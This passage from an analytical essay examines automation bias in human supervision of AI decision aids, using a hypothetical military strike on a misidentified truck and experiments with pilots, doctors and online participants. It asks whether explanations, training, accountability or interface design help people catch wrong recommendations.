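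| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that 39 of the 40 students with the aid followed a wrong instruction at least once. It overstates the result when it concludes that they almost always followed such instructions, because on average they rejected about a third of them.

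Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the difference between students with the aid and those without it as a warning about modern cockpits. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students with it responded correctly to 5.6 on average, and those without it to 11.8. Overall, though, the students with the aid got five more events right. The aid is an improvement if every event counts equally, but it could be a disaster if people die mainly when the machine is wrong.

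The students took part for course credit after ten minutes of full practice, and nobody could get hurt, so they may have been more careless than an operator whose mistake could kill someone. But their gauges were always accurate, whereas the truck's operator had only a blurred picture, and an error that comes once a month may be harder to catch than one that comes every few minutes. So the 65% figure is not an estimate of how operators behave in war. The experiment does show that an aid can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen. Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent this. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier's later study of airline pilots found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

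### Doctors who got wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the results.

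| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are large, but part of each may reflect the help that right suggestions gave, because the figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones rather than aided doctors with unaided ones. Sánchez also points out that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than a system in clinical use would produce, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

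In a smaller study, experts deferred less to the software. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, some of which the software had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Nine readers are too few to prove that experts are immune to automation bias, and it clearly affected Dratsch's very experienced radiologists.

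Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. For cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it.

People may also judge a case correctly and still follow the machine's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of cancer risk. The estimates had no significant effect on how well they classified the images. But in 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. In the truck case, this would be like an operator who thinks the load looks like pipes but approves the strike because the software gives 0.90.

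*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

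Doctors may still do better with software than without it. The largest trial in Sánchez's review randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI support. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the support and 5.0 without it, and the support did not lead to proportionally more false alarms. Experimenters studying wrong advice have to supply plenty of it, whereas the Swedish trial used the software's real errors. The trial is therefore better evidence of the software's total effect, while the experiments are better evidence of what happens when it is wrong.

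### Targets, and too little trust

Mary Cummings tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight and assigning them to targets. Sharkey reports that when the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate, but doesn't say by how much.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system whose described competence varied. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected the results. A short introduction to a new system might therefore take an operator from excessive suspicion to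 excessive confidence. But the participants were answering a survey, so their decisions had no lethal consequences.

A group of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same kind of task in May 2025, and researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The results did not support the fear that decision-support software will necessarily increase accidents. Cadets are closer to real operators than psychology students are, but their target was also hypothetical.

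People can also trust a machine too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to the language model GPT-4 for a set of difficult cases. Sánchez gives a median score of 76% for the physicians with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. *Tool to Teammate*, a follow-up trial, started from this puzzle and mentions poor skill at questioning the model as one proposed explanation. The physicians may also have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but nobody tested that.

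Other researchers have found that people who watch an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when it still outperforms them. In war, such distrust can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose procedures favoured the machine, with the Navy's Aegis system, whose procedures favoured the crew, and people died by mistake under both.

### Competing causes

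People may accept a machine's recommendation because checking it takes effort, or because they trust the machine more than it deserves. The second explanation doesn't fit Skitka's students well. They thought their aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Jovchevski and colleagues report a pattern that may reconcile the two. In one of Skitka's studies, all the relevant information was in plain view, and a belief that computers decide better strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation. Where information was harder to get, such beliefs mattered much less than attention and effort. So effort may explain why the operator never opens a second source, and trust may explain why the trainee radiologist sees a harmless image and still changes the treatment.

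People are more likely to defer to a machine when they have a heavy workload, but they also defer without one. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan. When people have too little time to check, calling their deference "bias" can be an excuse. Israeli analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some of the people whom the Lavender system listed as targets in Gaza. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts had no reasonable chance to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. That seems right, and it makes whoever set the pace responsible.

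Supervisors can also feel less responsible for a decision when a machine recommends it. The more Skitka's students agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility, the more errors of both kinds they made. But they answered after the flights, when anyone who had just followed bad instructions had a reason to say that the aid was in charge. People also tend to make less effort in groups than alone, and Cummings suggests that a computer may act as one more member of the group. She adds that screens and distance may form a "moral buffer" between operators and the people they kill. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants who could see the victim refused much more often to give what they thought were electric shocks. The idea that a label on a video image has an effect similar to hiding the victim is still a guess, and Cummings calls for more research.

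Finally, deference may be sensible. Suppose the software has labelled 1,000 trucks as rocket carriers, and 900 of the labels are right. Suppose also that the operator, judging by the picture alone, classifies 80% of trucks correctly, and that her mistakes are independent of the software's. She will disagree with the software on 260 trucks. It will be right on 180 of them (20% of 900) and she will be right on 80 (80% of 100). If she only wants to be right as often as possible, she should accept the software's label every time.

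But a wrongful strike and a missed launcher are different mistakes. If she holds fire on all 260 trucks, she spares 80 that carry no rockets and lets 180 launchers go. Holding fire is the better policy if killing a wrong driver is more than 2.25 times (180/80) as bad as missing a launcher. An operator who always defers to the software may have judged its accuracy correctly and still be wrong about how bad each mistake is.

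People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" covers different mechanisms that need different remedies, and that the usual response, more training or new procedures, doesn't address all of them.

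### What deference costs

Suppose a machine errs in 10% of its recommendations and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. Of 1,000 recommendations 100 are wrong, and 30 of those get through, or 3% of the total. If the reviewer starts deferring to the machine and catches only 20% of its errors, 80 get through, or 8%. In general, if the machine's error rate is *e* and the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, the share that gets through is

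*e*(1 − *c*).

A catch rate of 20% is plausible. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about that often when the suggestion was wrong. Skitka's students resisted 35% of the wrong instructions, a rate that would let errors through in 6.5% of cases.

By the same formula, a better machine can make matters worse. Suppose engineers halve the error rate to 5%, and the reviewer, impressed by the improvement, catches only 20% of the errors instead of 70%. Errors then get through in 4% of cases, up from 3% before the improvement. The new machine is safer only if the reviewer still catches more than 40% of its errors. A manufacturer's test of the software alone would not detect this, so anyone who wants to judge such systems by tested performance needs tests that include the operator.

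A second reviewer who also catches 70%, and whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would reduce the 3% to 0.9%. But if both reviewers trust the same label, their mistakes are not independent, and the second may relax because the first has already approved.

Appropriate reliance means rejecting wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice, so a high catch rate is not enough either. A supervisor who decided by coin toss would catch half of the errors, but she would also reject 450 of the 900 correct recommendations, and 10% of the strikes she approved would still be wrong.

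Human review cannot make up for using software in the wrong place. On the truck's road, about eleven in twelve of the trucks that scored 0.90 were not carriers. An operator who rejected 70% of the misidentified trucks and approved every strike on a real carrier would still hit more than three other trucks for each carrier.

### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines, and judges each arrangement by whether it leaves room for deliberate thought.

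| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
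| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

The truck case is at level 3, which Sharkey rejects because of automation bias. The missile experiment is the main evidence for this bias. An operator who only has to approve a target doesn't have to find a reason for attacking it, so she is likely to accept the machine's choice without looking for evidence against it. At level 4, a short time limit also encourages the fast thinking that suppresses doubt, and the attack goes ahead if she does nothing. Sharkey argues that this default reverses the protection that the law of war gives to civilians.

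To illustrate the second problem, suppose 100 recommendations arrive, 10 of them wrong. The operator has time to review only 60, including 6 of the wrong ones, and she catches 70% of those 6. At level 3, where nothing happens without her approval, about 2 wrongful strikes get through. At level 4, with the same software and the same operator skill, the 40 she didn't review also go ahead. Four of those are wrong, which brings the total to about 6 wrongful strikes.

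Sharkey argues that for control to be meaningful, the person must know the full situation in the target area when the attack starts and be able to notice changes since it was planned. The person must also take an active part in the thinking, have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to call off the attack. The operator in the truck case could refuse, but she had only one dusty picture and sixty seconds, so she met few of the other conditions.

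These conditions are more convincing than the levels. A level 2 operator who picks from a list of 300 names in an hour deliberates less than a level 3 operator who has a day and an observer on the ground for one target. Sharkey partly concedes this, warning that people may simply take the top name on a ranked list. Rejecting level 3 outright also goes beyond the evidence. In the missile experiment, operators did worse when the advice was wrong, but that doesn't show that they did worse overall than people choosing targets by themselves. Skitka's students did better overall with their aid. Sharkey could reply that an army must not trade one civilian's life for better average results elsewhere. That is a strong moral argument, but experiments on automation bias can't prove it.

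### Training

Skitka's second experiment compared several remedies on the same simulator, with 144 students who flew alone or in pairs. Experimenters told some students only that they could check the aid's instructions, and told others that they must. They also told a third group to check, and taught it about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

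Only the lesson about errors helped. Students who received it followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, against 3.84 in the group with ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. The order to check, the word on the screen and the second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. If operators resemble these students, putting "operator must verify" in an army's manual therefore does very little. The result for pairs is weaker evidence, because the second student also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

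Even after the lesson, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The physicians in Pakistan had far more training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped the physicians, but not enough.

Kahn and colleagues recommend standards that users must meet before they operate a system. Their example is Tesla, which in December 2023 recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. The update came with a written summary that drivers could ignore, and no test of whether they understood it. A useful test for the operator in the truck case would show her a hundred trucks from roads like hers and have her find the wrong labels.

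Operators may also need training to keep up the skill of working without the machine, since someone who can no longer recognise a launcher by eye cannot correct the software. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the study suggests but does not prove that using AI weakened the doctors' skill.

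### Accountability

Making people answer for their choices improves their performance in some experiments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students justify their strategies and results after simulated flights. Cummings reports that these students made fewer errors of both kinds and did better overall.

With professional pilots, however, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so the experiment added little. It is also possible that careful people both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making people feel accountable might not make them more careful.

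Accountability can also backfire. An operator who expects trouble for overruling software that turns out to be right, but sympathy for following software that turns out to be wrong, will follow it. Sánchez describes a similar bind for doctors, who may be liable for accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. One proposal in the review is that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the system made it, and should record their reasons. In the truck case, the operator could cite the visible launch rail but not the score of 0.90.

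Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, so that nobody can leave the checking to someone else. This conflicts with the common idea that two signatures are safer than one. The conflict is smaller if the second person works from different evidence, such as a second drone's pictures without the label, and doesn't know what the first person decided.

### Time, workload and the order of events

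An operator needs enough time to get evidence that could change her mind. If a second drone takes four minutes to arrive, an operator who waits for it each time can handle 15 alerts an hour. An army that expects 60 an hour needs four operators and enough drones for them, or a higher threshold for alerts. Otherwise it has decided to leave most alerts unchecked, even if its manual requires checks.

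More time alone may not stop supervisors from accepting a wrong recommendation. The UK Post Office prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias, although the system used no AI. The Post Office had plenty of time and none of the pressure of combat, but it found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were thieves than that the software was wrong. Sánchez also argues, against the common view, that slower thinking would not prevent most diagnostic errors, because gaps in knowledge contribute about as much as hasty judgment. An operator who has never seen a pipe rack could study one for an hour and still mistake it for a launch rail.

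Designers can instead change the order in which people see information. Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own view before they consult the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and check any disagreement. The truck's operator would see the picture first, enter what she thought it showed, and only then see the label. This would keep the label from framing her search, but it would use up part of her sixty seconds. The proposal hasn't been tested in this form. Jovchevski and colleagues want systems to create some friction, for instance by showing operators questions that make them reconsider or evidence against the recommendation.

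Some evidence supports warning people about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating calculated from the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. The physicians may also have deferred partly to the light instead of to ChatGPT, which would be dangerous when all the models make the same mistake.

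Whatever remedy an army chooses, it has to find out whether operators catch more errors, and it can't tell this from the share of recommendations they reject. If the software errs in 10% of cases and operators catch a fifth of the errors, they reject 2% of recommendations. If it errs in 2% of cases and they catch every error, they also reject 2%. The army makes 80 wrongful strikes per 1,000 recommendations in the first case and none in the second. To measure the catch rate, an army could plant 50 wrong labels in an exercise. Operators who catch 70% of errors would find about 35 of them, and those who catch 20% would find about 10. Operators who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder than usual, so their catch rate in real operations is likely to be lower.

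## Whether explanations make supervisors judge better

An explanation on the operator's screen can save a wrongly labeled driver only if it leads the operator to reject the label. The first view, which makes reasons a condition of lawful use, relies partly on the hope that explanations will do this. Supporters of tested performance fear that explanations make people trust a machine more even when it is wrong. Both sides can cite experiments, and the results depend on what the researchers measured and how easily people could check the explanation.

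### What an experiment has to measure

Researchers often ask people whether they understood the software, trusted it or found it useful. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, highlights one carefully designed experiment in which 118 people saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual explanations reported the most understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings don't show whether they would have caught more of the software's mistakes.

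Higher accuracy can also be a misleading sign that explanations improve people's judgment. An experiment that compares explained advice with no advice can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice, so researchers also need a group that sees the same advice unexplained. Even that isn't enough if the machine is much more accurate than the people, because an explanation can then raise their score just by making them follow the advice more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with explained advice, while the software alone was right 87.0% of the time.

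The useful measure is appropriate reliance, with right and wrong advice scored separately. Suppose a share *r* of the labels is right, and the operator accepts a share *a* of the right labels and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The share of labels she handles appropriately is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*).

If an explanation raises both *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, this share changes by *d*(2*r* − 1). It therefore rises whenever more than half the labels are right, even though the operator is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 labels are right, an operator who accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones handles 760 appropriately. If a heat map raises those rates to 90% and 70%, she handles 840 appropriately, but wrongful strikes rise from 60 to 70. On the truck's road, where only about one label in twelve was right, the same heat map would reduce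 the number she handles appropriately and increase wrongful strikes.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports improved accuracy in a pilot that used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The result therefore does not show whether participants judged better or simply followed the advice more often.

### DARPA's programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to make models that people could understand, without losing much performance, and to help users trust them to the right degree. Its planners had in mind analysts who must decide which of a machine's findings to pursue, and operators who send autonomous vehicles on missions. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation.

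A 2021 retrospective by David Gunning and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them online and unsupervised. Users preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Some teams found explanations most helpful when the AI was wrong, as the first view requires.

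That last finding deserves some caution because the retrospective attributes each lesson to one or two teams and does not pool their results, and two of its writers had managed the programme. But later experiments had similar findings about difficulty and effort.

### Adding an explanation to a recommendation

In their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues used software that was about as accurate as the participants, so that simply following it would not make them more accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, kept those who passed a screening test, and had them judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the software's answer and its confidence level, while others also saw highlighted words or a written argument for the answer.

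On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. With highlighted words they reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from explanations on any of the tasks, even when an expert had written them. Explanations tended to make people accept the software's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the law school questions, 63% of people rated the software useful when it gave its most elaborate explanations, compared with 45% when it gave only its confidence, but accuracy was not significantly higher with the explanations.

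Book reviews were an exception. When the software was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the software's confidence. But people easily spotted most of those mistakes by themselves, and participants were told after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have learnt to ignore the software.

Doctors are closer to the truck's operator than online workers are, because they have professional training and their mistakes can kill. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six,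 the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to find pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps over the chest X-rays. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the advice changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Source of the advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
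|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, which could be chance. Their true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so Jabbour and colleagues have not ruled out a benefit, but they have shown that nobody should count on heat maps to undo the damage.

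The heat maps in this experiment did reveal the fault. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps marked irrelevant things, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. A clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the model was reacting to age. So even a faithful explanation may fail to correct a supervisor who has to work out for herself what fault it reveals.

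The review of medical imaging also describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

### What the pooled results show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no advice (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples, so an army has little reason to expect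 that replacing its heat map with another common format would solve the problem.

Results also vary a lot around the averages. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an income-prediction experiment in which similar examples helped people when the AI was right, while feature attributions tended to make them follow it when it was wrong. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI gave wrong advice with low confidence, explanations reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought but increased it among those who do. This is a guess, but people who enjoy such thought may have found ways to make sense of a bad explanation.

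*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* also provides evidence for the first view. It studied people without medical training reading radiology reports. Some participants and the AI both started with a wrong answer, and seeing the AI's explanation for its answer led these participants to the right one. An explanation can evidently prompt someone to think again, though laypeople reading reports at leisure are unlike an operator who has to decide about a strike.

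*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations affected people's willingness to follow the advice about equally whether it was right or wrong, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad. The gain looks like the one in the formula, where an operator who becomes more willing to accept every label handles more of them appropriately as long as most are right.

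### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide, often without realising it, whether checking the machine is worth the effort. If following an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, they will often do neither. An explanation should therefore help only when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem unaided.

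One study used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, seeing the route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On 50-by-50 mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

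The researchers then gave other people the same route in words, as a long list such as "left, up, right, up". This was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace every step. When the researchers instead coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people will reject bad advice if the error is obvious enough. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

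These results fit the failures in the clinic. Anyone can see that a route is wrong when its line goes through a wall, but a doctor has to work out what a heat map over a bone implies before it proves anything. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that the explanation of every wrong answer contained a visible error, which real software cannot guarantee.

Suppose the targeting software marks a spot on a picture of a pipe rack and labels it "launch rail". If the spot shows only the edge of the rack, the operator might see the mistake in two seconds. If the software highlights the long cylinders, checking won't expose the error, however quick it is, because pipes are also long cylinders. She needs something that prompts her to consider what else the cylinders could be.

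### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, and found no significant differences between them.

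| Result for identifying the ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that forcing made people slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67% correct, against 72% when they saw the advice at once. This makes little difference for meals, but an army that regards killing a civilian as worse than letting a launcher pass could be better off accepting more errors when the AI is right to get fewer when it is wrong.

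The people who had to decide first started in the same position as those with no AI, so some of them probably gave up correct answers when the software disagreed. A targeting system could prevent this by getting more evidence whenever the operator and the software disagree. If the operator is right about 80% of trucks, the software is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 260 of 1,000 labels and both be wrong on 20. At 60 alerts an hour, about 16 would need a second drone, compared with 60 if every alert were checked. If the second drone always settled the disagreement correctly, 20 wrong labels would get through, compared with 100 if the operator always accepted the software's answer. In dust, however, the same cylinders might mislead both the operator and the software, and more wrong labels would get through.

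People did not much like the systems with forcing, and rated them as more complex than those that gave advice at once. People who trusted and liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An army that chose its interface by asking operators which one they preferred might therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't, so the benefit may depend on the operator.

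### Evidence for and against

Tim Miller, who imagined the surgeon with no reasons, thinks the usual explanation comes at the wrong point in the decision. The machine gives an answer and then reasons for it, which draws attention away from other answers. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which shows people the evidence for and against each possibility they are considering, without necessarily recommending one. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for images that can show users which features of a skin lesion count for or against each possible diagnosis.

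The evidence can carry numbers. The weight of evidence *e* for a hypothesis *h* is

log [ *P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*) ],

which is positive if *e* is more likely when *h* is true and negative if it is less likely. Suppose long cylinders are four times as common on rocket carriers as on other trucks, and that the camera fails to show a launch rail four times as often with other trucks as with carriers. With logarithms to base 2, the cylinders have a weight of +2 and the missing rail −2, so together they leave the odds where they were. The weights add up this simply only if neither observation affects the other, once one knows what kind of truck it is. Dust breaks that condition, because it can hide a rail and also make a load of pipes look like rockets.

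In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a system built on these weights. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people given either a recommendation or an explanation without one. They were also slightly more likely than those given a recommendation to reject correct advice. Bansal and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. When their software had low confidence in its answer, it also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but they were not significantly more accurate.

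In the truck case, this design might have helped most by changing what the operator saw. To show evidence for "pipe lorry", the system would have had to search for some, and the depot report was in its database. But if the report had been missing, an empty column for contrary evidence might have reassured her more than the score did.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) says that evaluative AI also takes more mental effort, that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and that the effort can be worthwhile when the decision-maker has time to explore. Miller accepts that plain recommendations may still work best when people must make a very large number of decisions. An operator with 60 alerts an hour is close to that situation, although the consequences of each mistake are far worse.

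### An option generator

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, propose that military AI should only generate options and leave people to judge between them. Such a system would show people what they could do, while Miller's helps them decide what is true. For the truck, the options might include striking now, waiting four minutes for a second drone, warning the town, and stopping the truck at a checkpoint. Based on the decision record, nobody seems to have considered the last two.

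Such a list could help an operator who feels she can only approve or refuse. It would also make the choice more clearly hers than pressing a button beside the machine's preferred answer would. But what the machine leaves out or puts at the top can still influence her. An option worded "destroy the rocket carrier" also assumes that the target is a rocket carrier, which is the fact in doubt. A safer list would state the uncertainty in each option and the harm that waiting could do. French and Lindsay's case rests on argument, so how operators under pressure would use such a list remains uncertain.

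### Sixty seconds above a road

In Bansal's experiment, people took about 17 seconds to judge a review and about a minute for a logic question, which is longer than the operator took to approve the strike. The waiting design in the meal experiment would use up half the sixty seconds before the truck reached the town. Deciding before the label appeared might take her only a few seconds if she had to press a button for "carrier", "other" or "can't tell". Comparing evidence for several hypotheses would take longer, and is probably better suited to the staff who draw up target lists hours or days earlier.

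Some differences between the experiments and the road case suggest that soldiers would do better than the participants did. Online workers risk only a few cents, and the maze experiment suggests that people check more when more is at stake. Soldiers can also practise with one system for months. But the operator also fears letting a launcher through to the town, which discourages checking. The clinicians had professional training and still lost eleven points to bad advice, although they too were judging written cases, with no real patient at stake.

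Other differences between the experiments and real strikes make the results look too hopeful. A careful person can always find the answer to a maze on the screen, but a picture taken through dust may not contain enough information to distinguish pipes from rockets, however carefully someone checks the explanation. Participants in several of these experiments also learnt, at least in training, when they had been wrong, which seldom happens after a strike.

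The experiments give weak support to a rule that every label must come with an explanation. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, as supporters of the second view say, but they don't always, and the small average gain Haag found counts against banning explanations from the screen. A better rule for the operator would require the display to show something she can check in seconds that would look different if the label were wrong, such as an enlarged view of the supposed launch rail. This fits Nathan Wood's emphasis on how well people and machines work together, and it doesn't require her to understand the network. Engineers and investigators may still need explanations, and they have days to test them.

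An army could test which screen works by randomly assigning operators to see the label alone, the label with a heat map, or the picture first, all with a sixty-second limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of wrong labels caught, it would need about 290 wrong labels in each group, and more if the same operators judged many of them. If the software errs in 10% of cases, each group would need about 2,900 labels in total. The army would also have to count how many real launchers each group let through.

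## What investigators could reconstruct after real deaths

In an experiment, researchers plant the machine's errors and count how many of them people miss. After a real death, investigators have to find out what the machine indicated, what people did with it, which records survived, and whether those records support people's explanations. Naval and transport investigators have done this in great detail. For recent strikes in Gaza, Iraq and Iran, the public has seen far too little data for anyone to do the same.

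### An airliner over the Gulf

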